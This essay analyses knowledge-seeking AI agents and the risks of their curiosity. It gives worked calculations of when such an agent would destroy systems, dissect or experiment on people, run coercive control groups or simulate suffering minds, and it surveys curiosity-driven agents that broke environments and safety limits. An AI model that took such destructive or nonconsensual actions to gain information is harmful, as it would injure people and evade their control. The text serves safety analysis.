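The agent treats a suspected trap in the same way. Suppose it thinks there is a 90% chance that a door leads into a trap and a 10% chance that the room behind it is harmless and empty. Going through would settle the question, for an expected gain of 0.47 bits. The theory counts this gain even if the room is a trap, because the agent's blank observations there are evidence. While the agent has 200 bits to learn elsewhere, it would lose 180 of them on average by going in, so it stays out. Once it has less than about half a bit left to learn elsewhere, it goes in.

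This calculation includes only the agent's own losses. The Swiss researchers control their pumps from Zurich, and if an agent did the same and the rock collapsed, it would lose only the information from its instruments in the tunnel. If it had a working copy of itself on another machine, it could risk its own hardware too.

### Agents that have to try everything

Some reward-seekers put themselves at much greater risk. In the theorem by Cohen and colleagues, agents are destroyed or incapacitated because they are guaranteed to eventually act optimally in any computable environment. Incapacitated here means that the agent no longer has any recognizable opportunity to destroy itself. The proof assumes that the true environment has no "heaven", a course of action that keeps rewards close to the maximum forever.

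Suppose the agent has pulled a lever 99 times and gained nothing. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen, but in it the hundredth pull brings maximum rewards forever. An agent that never pulled the lever again would do badly in that environment, which would break the guarantee. The same argument applies after any number of pulls, so the agent must keep pulling the lever, and must keep trying everything else it repeatedly has the chance to do. If one of these actions has a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, its chance of surviving 500 tries is about 0.7%, and this falls toward zero as the tries continue.

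As a child, one of the researchers wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, and it bothered him that he could not settle the question. An agent with the guarantee would have to jump, and Catt (2022) sums up its fate in his doctoral thesis, *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, as "essentially it will die".

The theorem holds for any event, not just self-destruction. If an agent with the guarantee can burst a dam, it will eventually either do so or lose the opportunity.

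The theorem applies to Inq, the Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner described in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*. Inq collects rewards but explores like a knowledge-seeker. It considers "expeditions" of every length, each of which maximizes expected information gain over a set number of steps. The more information an expedition is expected to yield, the more likely Inq is to follow it, up to a limit.

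Inq's short expeditions help explain why it is so reckless. A one-step expedition ignores everything the agent could learn after the next observation, so a fatal experiment worth 3 bits beats a safe one worth 2. A knowledge-seeker with a long horizon would subtract the bits it would lose by dying and choose the safe experiment. While there is plenty to learn, Inq can take up to half its actions from one-step expeditions.

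Cohen and colleagues tested Inq and two other reward-seeking agents in simulated mazes of ten by ten tiles. Each tile had a 20% chance of holding a trap, which gave the agent a reward of −30 at every later step. All three agents explored until they fell into traps. An agent that left its exploration to a mentor avoided the traps, but it lacks Inq's guarantee of eventually acting optimally.

The theorem does not apply directly to a pure knowledge-seeker, because the guarantee is about rewards and this agent has none. The promise of heaven doesn't attract it either. But it may pull the lever again, because it can't be certain that the hundredth pull will turn out like the first 99. If pulling the lever is dangerous, a patient knowledge-seeker has reason to leave it until last.

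### Watching first and dissecting last

The agent weighs the destruction of other things in much the same way as its own destruction. Suppose the agent has only one system to study, and that it learns different things from watching the system than from dissecting it. Watching yields 1 bit a day, while dissecting yields 50 bits at once and nothing afterwards.

| Days left | Dissect today | Only watch | Watch, then dissect on the last day |
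|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 bits | 1 bit | 50 bits |
| 10 | 50 bits | 10 bits | 59 bits |
| 50 | 50 bits | 50 bits | 99 bits |
| 365 | 50 bits | 365 bits | 414 bits |

The agent's best plan is always to watch the system until the last day and then dissect it. The system's option value, the information the agent could still get from it later, delays its destruction but doesn't prevent it. If the agent had to choose between dissecting today and never dissecting, it would spare the system when more than 50 days remained.

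The result depends on what "the last day" means. Leike and Hutter allow the end of the agent's horizon to change over time. If the end is a fixed date, the agent dissects the system on that date. If the agent always looks 365 days ahead, the last day moves one day later every day, so the agent keeps planning the dissection and postponing it for as long as watching still teaches it something.

Discounting changes the answer again. Suppose the agent has no last day but has a daily discount factor of γ. Dissecting today is worth 50 bits, while watching today and dissecting tomorrow is worth 1 + 50γ. Waiting is better if

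1 > 50 × (1 − γ)

which means the agent waits if it discounts by less than 2% a day. At 1% a day, watching forever is worth 100 bits, so the agent leaves the system alone. At 5% a day, watching forever is worth only 20 bits, and it dissects the system today. Because a risk of removal acts like a discount, people who might switch the agent off give it a reason to dissect sooner.

Even the patient agent eventually dissects the system if watching it gradually yields less information. With a discount of 1% a day, it does so once watching yields less than half a bit a day. If the daily yield starts at 1 bit and falls by 1% each day, this happens after 69 days.

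The protection also disappears if dissection reveals everything that watching would have shown. Opening the machine in the steel case gave the agent all 3 bits, including the 1 bit it could have learned by watching the shaft. The agent therefore has no reason to watch such a machine first, and with any discounting it opens the case immediately.

The agent may also destroy a system because it can learn faster elsewhere. If it could learn 2 bits a day elsewhere, it would not spend its days watching a system that yields 1, so it would lose nothing by dissecting that system immediately and moving on.

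### The value of waiting for a better method

Economists have studied a similar problem in irreversible decisions. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area when the benefits of preserving it are uncertain. They showed that if better information may arrive later, developing the area now is less worthwhile, because it removes the chance to act on that information. This holds even for a decision-maker who does not mind risk.

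A knowledge-seeker risks a comparable loss if it acts when its methods may soon improve. Suppose it can cut open a unique fossil today and learn 50 bits, but there is an even chance that next year it will have a scanner that would reveal 80 bits. If it waits, it can scan the fossil if the scanner arrives and cut it open otherwise, so it expects 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 50 = 65 bits. Cutting the fossil open today therefore yields 15 fewer bits on average. But if the agent discounts future information by more than about 23% a year, it will cut the fossil open today.

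Archaeologists often leave part of a site unexcavated because digging destroys the layers of soil that show how objects relate to one another, and later archaeologists, many of them not yet born, may have better ways to study them. A knowledge-seeker, by contrast, counts only what it will learn itself, so if it had a fixed last day, it would dig up the rest of the site before then.

### Why duplicates weaken the protection

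Suppose there are two identical machines, each like the system that yields 1 bit a day if watched or 50 bits at once if dissected. The agent has 365 days and can watch or dissect one machine a day. If it dissects one today and watches the other for the remaining 364 days, it learns 414 bits. This equals its best total for a single machine, but it gets 50 of those bits immediately. With any discounting, the agent therefore dissects one of the two machines today, even if it is patient enough that it would have spared a single machine.

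The agent has a reason to dissect more machines only if they differ. Suppose a thousand machines share a design, but each has its own flaw that only dissection reveals. Dissecting a machine yields 2 bits about its flaw, while watching any of them yields the same 1 bit a day about the design, so the agent learns more from another dissection than from another day of watching. Given enough time, it would dissect 999 machines, watch the remaining one, and dissect that one on the last day.

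The objective therefore protects rare systems more than common ones, though whether people are alike enough to count as duplicates is a separate question. A complete recording or an accurate simulation can also serve as a duplicate. If the agent can learn everything from it that it would learn by watching the original, it has no further use for the intact original.

### Diminishing returns

Repeating an experiment usually teaches less each time. Cohen and colleagues give the example of an action that succeeds with an unknown probability, where the agent starts out considering every probability from 0 to 1 equally likely. The expected gain from one more try falls roughly in proportion to the number of tries so far. If half of the earlier tries succeeded, the gains are:

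| Tries so far | Expected gain from the next try |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.28 bits |
| 10 | 0.058 bits |
| 100 | 0.0070 bits |
| 1,000 | 0.00072 bits |

If each trial gives one animal a dose of poison that either kills it or doesn't, the agent needs about 2,400 animals to learn 5 bits about the death rate, and about 2.4 million to learn 10 bits. It will usually switch to a more informative experiment long before then.

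However, the agent may move on to harming something else. A thousand trials on one species yield about 4.4 bits in total. If the death rates of different species are unrelated under the agent's hypotheses, one trial on each of a thousand species yields 279 bits. Diminishing returns therefore limit how often the agent repeats an experiment, but encourage it to experiment on many different things. Orseau expected similar behavior. He said in the MIRI interview that the knowledge-seeker is not "a monomaniac agent", and thought it would leave a source of information after a while, explore elsewhere, and perhaps come back later.

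Agents that also pursue rewards can stop experimenting. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) analyzes an agent that adds a bonus for information to its rewards, and the bonus shrinks each time the agent repeats an action. In one problem, the agent chooses between a safe action and a risky one that is better. With probability at least 1/24, it tries the risky action a limited number of times and then takes the safe one forever.

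Cohen and colleagues give a similar example with a simplified version of AIXI. A safe action always gives half the maximum reward. Another action may start giving the full reward at some unknown step, or may never give any. If the agent tries the uncertain action at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever give a reward falls to 1 in 103. The agent then stops trying it, because another attempt would probably just forfeit the safe reward. A knowledge-seeker has no safe reward to lose. If it next tried the uncertain action at step 1,000, it would expect to gain 0.07 bits, so it would try unless it could learn more from something else.

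## Experiments on people, and the claim that humans are too interesting to harm

A knowledge-seeking agent spares a system as long as it can learn more by keeping the system intact than by taking it apart. Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, has argued since 2023 that an AI would have this reason to keep people. He accepts that a curious AI would want to study people, and concludes that it would want them to survive.

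### How Musk makes the argument

In a live audio discussion on Twitter in July 2023, Musk argued that a superintelligence would find humans too interesting to harm. Shin (2023), in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I*, quotes him as saying that to a superintelligence "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity". He thought that all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system combined were probably less interesting than people. As Astral Codex Ten recounts, he preferred relying on an AI's curiosity to programming morality into it, because somebody would have to decide whose morality to program.

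Musk gave a fuller version of this argument in a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. xAI's mission is to understand the universe, and Musk reasoned that an AI with that mission would want to know where humanity is heading. In his view, eliminating people would free up only enough resources for a few more robots or solar cells. The robots would be identical, and the AI would lose "the information associated with humanity". He said these were probabilities, not certainties.

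In July 2026, Musk said in The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026) that a truth-seeking and curious AI "will foster humanity". He also thought people were unlikely to be in control in ten years, just as chimpanzees could not be in charge of humans.

Musk repeated the argument to his biographer Walter Isaacson in a podcast that premiered on October 20, 2026, the date announced in *Musk tells Isaacson "AI and robots" will need to fix deficit* (Allen, 2026). In a Chinese translation, 钛媒体's *马斯克最新访谈* ("Musk's latest interview"), he argues that a curious AI would support people in order to see what they become, but probably wouldn't care about running their affairs. He compares this to how people leave chimpanzees to live in their jungle habitat without managing their daily lives.

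Musk doesn't define curiosity or interest. The knowledge-seeking agent is one exact version of a maximally curious AI, and for that agent his argument needs three premises:

1. People carry an unusual amount of information.
2. The agent preserves whatever is informative.
3. Preserving people means leaving them unharmed.

### Whether people carry unusually much information

People make plans, react to each other and change their minds, so a knowledge-seeking agent's hypotheses should give conflicting predictions about them for longer than about a Martian crater. Scott Alexander rejects Musk's conclusion, but says on Astral Codex Ten that he too would like to think people are objectively more interesting than moon rocks.

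But being more interesting than rocks is not enough to protect people, because a maximizer compares them with everything else it could study or build. Patel asked Musk whether humans are really the most interesting collection of atoms, and suggested that an AI could make a million varieties of robot. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, raised the same objection in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*. If robots are boring because they are all the same, he asked, why wouldn't the AI make them different?

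A better answer to this than Musk's is that an agent that designs a robot already knows a lot about how it will behave, so it has less to learn from watching it. Nobody designed people, so the agent doesn't start with that knowledge about them. But this advantage is limited, because the agent could also learn by building things whose behavior depends on physics it doesn't yet understand, such as a particle accelerator.

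The most informative thing about people may also be something unexpected. Alexander imagines that the most complex and unpredictable thing about humans is how their fingerprints form. A curious AI might then grow a trillion fingers in vats and take no interest in food or anything else people enjoy.

### A bit about a person and a bit about a rock

The formal objective does not value a bit about a person above a bit about a rock. Suppose the agent doesn't know whether a certain rock contains gold, or whether a certain child is allergic to penicillin. If the two questions are unrelated and each answer is equally likely, then

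entropy about both = 1 bit about the rock + 1 bit about the child = 2 bits

Answering either question leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, so if the agent has time for only one, it has no preference between them. Entropy depends only on the probabilities of the hypotheses, not on what they are about.

The agent's choice also depends on its prior. If it is already 99% sure that the child has no allergy, the question about the child is worth only 0.08 bits, so the agent examines the rock. A question's importance to science doesn't add to its value in bits. A yes-or-no question about a law of physics is worth at most 1 bit, however many events the law governs, although the answer may help the agent plan later experiments.

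People can still get more of the agent's attention, because there is more to learn about them. If the agent could learn 1,000 bits from a person and 10 from a rock in the same time, it would study the person. But it would prefer 101 unrelated rocks if it could study them all just as quickly.

However, this attention may not be good for the person. The agent can learn about the allergy by asking the parents, reading medical records or injecting the child with penicillin. An agent that was already sure of the answer would have no reason to do any of these. People's complexity therefore makes both watching them and experimenting on them more valuable. This is the point of Alexander's remark about fruit flies, which scientists harm because they find them interesting.

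### Whether the agent preserves what it finds informative

The claim that a curious agent preserves its sources of information is partly right, because keeping them preserves the option of learning from them later. Musk can use this to answer Mowshowitz, who wrote that the question "where will humanity go?" is easiest to answer if the answer is "nowhere". That is a good objection to an AI that wants certainty, like the one that empties the solar system. But a knowledge-seeking agent that killed everybody would never find out what they would have become, so it has a reason to let humanity's future happen as long as it expects to learn from it.

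That reason weakens as the agent learns. Alexander points out that scientists have sometimes made colonies of extremely happy rats to see what would happen. Once they knew, they went back to experiments such as timing how long rats struggle before they drown. He expects a curious AI to lose interest in human flourishing in the same way, and suggests that after a thousand years of it, the AI might find a species of intelligent lizard-people more interesting.

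Humans being interesting is also a much stronger reason to preserve humanity as a whole than to spare any one person. Suppose the agent expects to learn a billion bits by watching the world's roughly 8 billion people, and that this total falls in proportion to the number of people it removes. If it dissects 4,000 of them, it removes one person in two million and loses 500 bits, so dissection is worthwhile if it yields more than an eighth of a bit per person. An AI could therefore agree with everything Musk says about the value of humanity's future and still carry out Alexander's plan to dissect a few thousand people.

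Alexander himself expects a curious superintelligence to scan everybody, destroy the originals because they are inconvenient, and run simulations from the scans. But simulations can't show which hypothesis about people is true, so a knowledge-seeking agent still unsure how people and societies develop would have a reason to keep some of the originals.

### Whether preserving people means leaving them unharmed

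The premise that preserved people would be unharmed is the weakest of the three. Shin compares Musk's idea to "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", a 1967 story in which a supercomputer kills everyone except five people, whom it keeps alive and tortures. Alexander suggests that an AI might keep humans in tanks and poke them to see what happens. In both cases the AI finds people interesting and preserves them.

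Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reply to Musk in *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They start with an AI that cares only about symmetry. It would not need to protect people for their symmetrical bodies or the many wheels they make, because it could rearrange the atoms in their bodies into something more symmetrical, or build factories that make symmetrical objects more efficiently.

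Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even if the AI did need humans, it would not need them to be free and happy. They compare this to egg production. People have no better way to make eggs than to keep hens, but they still put hens in factory farms, because cramped conditions were the cheapest way to get the most eggs. Farmers have also bred chickens that lay faster, and some that grow so much breast meat that they can't walk. Pressure to treat the birds better comes from people who care about chickens for their own sake. They conclude that an AI that valued truth would likewise treat people well only if it separately cared about them.

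They see the same mistake in the work of Jürgen Schmidhuber, a co-author of *Planning to Be Surprised*. He believed that an AI that preferred to simplify things would love humans, because humans are such good simplifiers.

The comparison with eggs is strong when people are a means of producing truths, as when they do research for the AI, but weaker when the truths are about people. A caged hen lays much the same egg as a free one, but an agent that wants to know how free people behave has to leave at least some people free. It still has a reason to cage others, because it doesn't know everything about how caged people behave either.

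Musk's comparison with chimpanzees has a similar problem. He told Patel that people could exterminate chimpanzees but have made protected zones for them instead. According to Axios' *Elon Musk*, he has also used apes as a warning, saying that when humans became much smarter than other primates, they pushed the rest into very small habitats. Human curiosity about chimpanzees hasn't reliably protected them. Scientists have watched them in the wild, but have also infected captive chimpanzees with hepatitis to study the disease and test vaccines.

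Patel questioned more generally whether truth-seeking leads to good behavior. He said that physicists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union made real discoveries, but nobody would conclude that they should have been given more power. Musk replied that scientists stuck in such a system don't necessarily believe in it, and mentioned that the Nazis nearly executed the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun. Patel pointed out that von Braun helped them anyway. The exchange supports Patel's point, because a scientist can be rigorous about physics whether or not he cares who gets hurt.

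### Why a curious agent would want control groups

Alexander suggests, perhaps jokingly, that an AI might make half of humanity suffer as a control group. Control groups are one of the best ways to learn about people, because people who make different choices usually differ in other ways too, a problem statisticians call confounding.

Suppose half of the patients with some disease choose to take a medicine. Of those who take it, 75% recover, compared with 50% of the others. The medicine might work, raising anybody's chance of recovery from 50% to 75%, or it might do nothing, and healthier patients might be more likely to choose it. If the agent can't observe how healthy the patients were beforehand, both hypotheses predict the same observations.

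The agent can separate the medicine's effect from the effect of patients' existing health by deciding at random who gets the medicine. Each group then contains the same mix of healthier and sicker patients, apart from chance differences.

| Recovery rate | The medicine works | The medicine does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who choose the medicine | 75% | 75% |
| Patients who choose not to take it | 50% | 50% |
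| Patients assigned the medicine at random | 75% | 62.5% |
| Patients assigned no medicine at random | 50% | 62.5% |

If the agent considers the explanations equally likely, it gains 0 bits by watching a million patients choose for themselves. The first patient it assigns to the medicine yields only about 0.013 bits, because recovery depends partly on luck. But a trial with 500 patients in each group yields more than 0.999 bits, almost everything there is to learn about which explanation is right.

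If the medicine works, about 125 people who would have recovered with it will not recover because they are in the untreated group. Human researchers accept risks like this within limits. They ask patients to consent, and may stop a trial early if one group is clearly doing better. The knowledge-seeking agent has no reason to do either unless it would learn more that way.

An agent that maximizes information gain would also have reason to run randomized experiments that people refuse to run. Researchers don't randomly assign children to hunger, neglect or lead poisoning, so they mostly have to study children who were already exposed to them, and the data are confounded. An agent that has read the whole scientific literature may therefore be most uncertain about the questions that researchers could settle only by doing harm.

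Most questions don't require an experiment on half of humanity. Each added person provides less information than the last, so going from 1,000 people to 8 billion would add only about 11 bits to what the agent knows about the size of an effect. An agent that could learn more from those people in some other way would stop long before then, but one with no better use for them would keep expanding the experiment to gain those bits.

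### The best case for leaving people alone

A defender of Musk could accept all this and still argue that a patient agent would do little harm. The agent can't restart human history after a failed experiment, and it has no second, undisturbed Earth for comparison. Once people know that a superintelligence is experimenting on them, everything they do is partly a reaction to it. The agent would then be observing frightened people living under an AI, and it might never learn how they would have behaved otherwise.

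The agent would also lose people's cooperation if they feared it. People can describe memories and motives that are hard to observe from outside, and they answer more honestly when they trust whoever is asking. They also volunteer for medical trials, run their own experiments, and publish the results.

These losses could be large. Suppose the agent learns 1 bit a day from watching each of 8 billion people, or about 2.9 trillion bits a year. If news of its dissections made people behave unnaturally, and so reduced that total by 0.1% for one year, the agent would lose 2.9 billion bits. If it dissected 4,000 people, it would have to learn about 730,000 bits from each to make up for the loss.

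The agent may not need to kill anyone to study human anatomy. More than 150,000 people die every day, so it would wait less than an hour for 4,000 bodies. Hospitals provide a steady supply of injuries, operations and rare diseases, and a superintelligent observer could measure much more about each patient than doctors do now. In the example of the medicine, it could check how healthy the patients were before they chose whether to take it. If the healthier ones did choose the medicine more often, and the medicine made no difference among equally healthy patients, the agent would have its answer without a trial.

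This is a better argument than the comparison with rocks, because it identifies a reason for the agent to prefer gentle methods. But that reason isn't enough to make people safe. A human brain has tens of billions of neurons, and the details of their wiring could easily hold more than 730,000 bits that the agent's hypotheses don't treat as noise. Some of what a brain does stops at death, so a dead brain is not always a substitute for a living one. And an experiment spoils the rest of the evidence only if people find out about it. If the agent could experiment on an isolated village in secret, it would lose little more than what it could have learned from that village.

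The argument also gives the agent a reason not to help people. A cure for malaria would disturb the natural course of human history, just as a new disease would. An agent that wanted to see what people do when left alone would withhold the cure, or give it to only some countries to compare the results. Musk expects a curious AI to foster humanity, but chimpanzees left alone in a forest still get sick and receive no help. Alexander makes a related objection on Astral Codex Ten, asking why a maximally curious AI would provide the age of plenty that Musk says he wants.

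### Experiments on simulated people

An agent that had finished its measurements might move its experiments into simulations. This would avoid physically harming people, but the simulated people might be able to suffer.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that an AI trying to understand human psychology might create a vast number of detailed simulated minds, put them in different situations, and delete them when they were no longer informative, much as scientists kill laboratory rats at the end of an experiment. If the simulations were conscious, the AI could do enormous harm without affecting anything outside its own computer. Bostrom called this "mind crime".

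Philosophers have not settled whether a simulated mind can be conscious, but the answer does not affect the agent's score. Alexander makes the same point about the simulated humans in his example, and adds that an AI might use crude simulations that need little computing power if those were enough. He compares them to the citizens in the game *SimCity*, who are little more than a set of preferences about traffic.

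Few people would worry about the feelings of a simulation as crude as a *SimCity* resident, but crude simulations are useful only for questions that don't depend on what they leave out. An agent that wanted to know how grief changes a person's judgment would need a simulation that reproduced whatever grief does to the mind. The more accurate the simulation was, the more reason there would be to suspect that the simulated person was actually grieving.

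Musk's own theory about simulations fits badly with the idea that being interesting keeps people safe. He told Patel that if people live in a simulation, its operators will probably shut it down when it gets boring, so the simulations that survive are the interesting ones. By that reasoning, the operators found human history interesting enough to keep the simulation running, but they also let wars and plagues happen in it.

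### When knowledge is only a means

An AI doesn't have to value knowledge for its own sake to experiment on people. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines someone asking a superintelligent machine to cure cancer as quickly as possible. The machine reads the medical literature within hours and comes up with millions of untested compounds. It then gives everyone tumors, because testing the compounds on all people at once is the fastest way to find a cure.

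Russell's machine is less dangerous than a knowledge-seeking agent in two respects. It seeks information only to complete its task, so once it has a cure it has no reason to run another trial, while a knowledge-seeking agent would continue for as long as it had something to learn. Russell's machine also has no reason to study how fast a tumor grows or what it does to a family, unless this would help it find the cure.

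Russell's machine is more dangerous than the knowledge-seeking agent in another respect. The knowledge-seeking agent would lose a great deal of information if it gave everybody cancer, because it could no longer observe healthy people. Russell's machine would lose nothing that matters to its goal, provided that enough subjects lived until the trials were finished. His instruction to be quick also works like a steep time discount, so the machine would reject a slower program of trials with volunteers even if it might find the same cure.

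In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence probably wouldn't feel anything like curiosity, but could still learn about the world and test hypotheses, just as a chess program wins without a drive to win. An AI with almost any ambitious goal would need to know how people respond to what it does. If experimenting on them were the quickest way to find out, it would have a reason to do so whether or not it found them interesting.

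## What curious agents have done in practice

Most curious agents act in video games and simulations, where a restart undoes any damage. Their designers also had to approximate information gain, often crudely. These agents still show how curiosity affects risk-taking, and a few of them broke things.

### Game players that learned to stay alive

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. The agents got no points and no signal that a game had ended. Each agent tried to predict what it would see after its next action, and its reward was the size of its error. Such an agent is closer to an entropy-seeker than to a knowledge-seeker, because pure noise keeps producing errors. In a maze, the agent took much longer to learn to reach the goal when the researchers added a television and let it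 change the channel.

The best version still outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games. In *Super Mario Bros.*, a curious agent discovered 11 levels and defeated bosses. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers reward players for reaching new things, so an agent that seeks new things often plays well too.

The agents also tended to avoid dying, although nobody penalized death. In Breakout, the player uses a ball to knock bricks out of a wall. An agent that ran out of lives went back to a complete wall, which it had seen many times and could predict well. By staying alive, it saw half-demolished walls, which were more complicated. Curiosity therefore gave the agent a reason both to protect itself and to keep breaking the wall.

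This caution depends on where the game restarts after a death. Burda and colleagues write that death is something "to be avoided only if it is boring". If the game restarted in a level the agent had never seen, the same reward could encourage it to die. If death were permanent, the agent couldn't learn to avoid it by dying repeatedly. The ideal knowledge-seeker doesn't need that experience, because it avoids any trap its hypotheses predict.

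One of these agents broke its environment. It controlled both paddles in a game of Pong, and its rallies grew so long that the emulator began to change colors at random and stopped responding. The agent had no way to foresee this side effect.

### Curiosity about danger

In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) found that curiosity can also draw an agent toward danger. They rewarded agents for seeing unfamiliar screens. In one episode of *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game full of deadly obstacles, the reward jumped when the agent lost a life and when it narrowly escaped an enemy.

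Agents that had collected all the points they could reliably get often kept playing with dangerous objects, jumping back and forth over a moving skull or moving between laser gates. The researchers suggest that dangerous situations stayed novel because they are hard to get into, so the agents had rarely seen them. These agents were also rewarded for points, so curiosity was not their only incentive.

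The researchers tested two versions of an agent driven only by curiosity on the same game. One counted only the novelty it could find before the current game ended. The other also counted what it could find after a restart, and it explored more rooms. The first agent treated a game over as the end of all reward, while the second only had to replay familiar rooms. This fits Ring and Orseau's view that the threat of death makes a knowledge-seeking agent more timid.

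*From Curiosity to Competence* (Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu, 2025) reports how often agents died while exploring a grid that contained lava, which ended the episode, and ice, on which they slid unpredictably. Over 10,000 steps, an agent rewarded only for information gain discovered more of the grid than the others, but it often died because it kept trying to predict its movements on the ice and slid into the lava. An agent rewarded only for control over its next position stayed where it started and never died. Adding the two rewards produced more discoveries per death than information gain alone.

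The deaths on the grid were accidents, since the agent was studying the ice and not the lava. An ideal knowledge-seeker that treated the sliding as random would stop experimenting with it after learning the probabilities. But Mantiuk and colleagues found that their agents often confused noise with learnable uncertainty when estimating information gain.

### Agents that plan toward the unknown

An agent rewarded for prediction errors finds out that something is new only after reaching it. Shyam, Jaśkowski and Gomez (2018), in *Model-Based Active Exploration*, built an agent called MAX that predicts in advance which situations will be new to it. MAX trains several models of its environment on different parts of its experience, then plans to reach situations where the models' predictions disagree. It measures this disagreement with the formula for expected information gain, applied to these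 few models instead of the full hypothesis class.

In one test, MAX moved along a chain of 50 states, where "left" and "right" had swapped effects in about half of them. It tried every possible move within about 15 episodes, while two standard methods had tried only 40% of them after 60 episodes. But when planning, MAX ignored how one observation would change the value of the next, so it sometimes planned to loop between two uncertain states instead of visiting many.

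*Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to agents that see only images. Its agent, Plan2Explore, seeks situations where five small models make different predictions. It explored simulated bodies without any task, then used what it had learned to make them walk, run and flip. Falls could not injure the simulated bodies, so the agent had no damage to avoid.

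*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) tested OPAX, an agent that seeks out whatever its model is uncertain about, on a simulated pendulum and a simulated cart balancing a pole. Both tasks had safety limits, but OPAX's objective did not include them. Within ten episodes OPAX had explored widely and broken the limits, while an agent with added constraints stayed inside them. This is good evidence that seeking uncertainty can by itself lead an agent past a safety limit. But breaking these limits destroyed nothing, so the test shows little about how the agent would treat something it could lose.

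### Robots that touch and look

Robots can do real damage, so designers often limit what the robots can do before they start exploring. *Learning What Matters* (2026) also points out that real-world interaction is expensive, which is a reason to explore sparingly. *CAVER* (2025) describes a robot that learns how objects sound by hitting them with a spring-driven metal rod. It takes turns among the objects, each time picking the spot that looks least like anything it has already struck. The spring determines how hard the rod hits, so the robot can't find out whether a harder blow would teach it more.

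Other robots gather information mainly by looking. In *EpicWorldModel* (2026), a robot in a simulated kitchen had to reach a fridge that it often couldn't see at first. Adding a term for uncertainty made it turn and move toward unseen parts of the room. This raised its success rate from 1/6 to 5/6 when the fridge was mostly hidden at the start.

Robots also collide with things by accident. *Deep Active Inference with Diffusion Policy and Multiple Timescale World Model* (2025) describes a robot that turned to get a better view when it was unsure where it was. In visual conditions unlike its training data, its collision figure rose to 1.563. The paper suggests that unfamiliar images had disrupted the robot's predictions and its judgment of its goal. These collisions were navigation errors, so they are not evidence that curiosity made the robot hit things.

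The same action can both provide information and put the agent at risk. *When Information is Worth the Risk* (2026) studies a robot on hazardous ground, where taking a path can reveal where the hazards are but also wreck the robot. The paper examines how different ways of weighing these two effects change the robot's choices.

### Language models that earn reward for information

Language models can gather information without touching anything. In an early version of this approach, Bachman, Sordoni and Trischler (*Towards Information-Seeking Agents*, 2016) trained agents to work out what a picture showed by asking to see small patches of it. The researchers assumed that the answer to a question never changes, so looking at one patch could not alter another.

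*Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (Hu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses information gain to train language models that search for documents. Its method samples several answers to a question with and without a retrieved document, and groups answers that mean the same thing. It uses the probabilities of these groups to represent the model's beliefs, and calculates how much the document reduced their entropy.

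However, a misleading document can also reduce entropy. Suppose a model considers four answers equally likely, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. It then reads a document that makes it 97% sure of a wrong answer and leaves 1% for each of the others. Its entropy falls by about 1.8 bits, although it now knows less about the truth. Hu and colleagues therefore base the reward on the correct answer:

reward = log₂(probability with the document) − log₂(probability without it)

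The misleading document scores log₂(0.01/0.25), or about −4.6 bits. Training also rewards a correct final answer. Average accuracy was up to 5.4% higher than with other methods that use retrieval.

Search queries don't destroy anything, so this model has little opportunity for a destructive experiment. But the reward itself doesn't discourage destruction, because it depends only on how the retrieved text changes the model's answers. If the model could also run commands on a live server, the same reward would reinforce a destructive command whose output helped it answer the question.

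In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained language models to explore text simulations of households, science experiments and crafting. They rewarded a model for the share it found of a list of items, such as reachable rooms and usable objects. With 100 steps and no task, Claude Opus 4.5 found 89.5% of the items on average, and the much smaller Qwen3-4B found 28.5%. Training Qwen3-4B only to explore raised its success rate on ordinary tasks from 23.4% to 48.7%.

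Developers therefore have a practical reason to reward exploration in models that can act. The reward in this study rises with each discovery and includes no penalty for ruining something.

### How these agents differ from the ideal one

None of these agents is a knowledge-seeking agent in the strict sense. The table compares six of them, including the agent in *Active Exploration for Robotic Manipulation* (2022), which combines information gain with a task reward.

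| Study | What stands in for information gain | Other reward | Horizon or restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burda and colleagues, 54 environments | Prediction error | None in the main tests | Games restart after a loss |
| Shyam and colleagues | Disagreement among models | None | 59-step episodes in the chain |
| Sekar and colleagues | Variance among five models' predictions | None while exploring | 1,000-step episodes |
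| Mantiuk and colleagues | Estimated gain from each step | None for the pure version | Lava ends the episode |
| *Active Exploration for Robotic Manipulation* | Information gain estimated from several models | Task reward | Plans 20 steps ahead, with a reset before each episode |
| Hu and colleagues | Rise in the probability of the correct answer | Correct final answer | Searches for one question at a time |

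Restarts make it especially hard to draw conclusions about destruction. If an agent breaks a machine at step 990 of a 1,000-step episode, it loses only ten steps of observation, because the machine is intact again in the next episode. Without restarts, it would lose everything it could still have learned from the running machine. An agent trained with restarts may therefore be too willing to break things.

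On the other hand, many of these environments contain nothing that the agent could learn about by taking it apart, which makes destructive experiments look rarer than they might be elsewhere. The two effects work in opposite directions, so the results do not provide a rate that applies to the real world.

### The missing measurement

None of these studies measured how often a pure information-maximizer chooses a destructive experiment when a harmless one is available. Mantiuk and colleagues came closest, but they counted the agent's own deaths, and most of the danger came from slipping.

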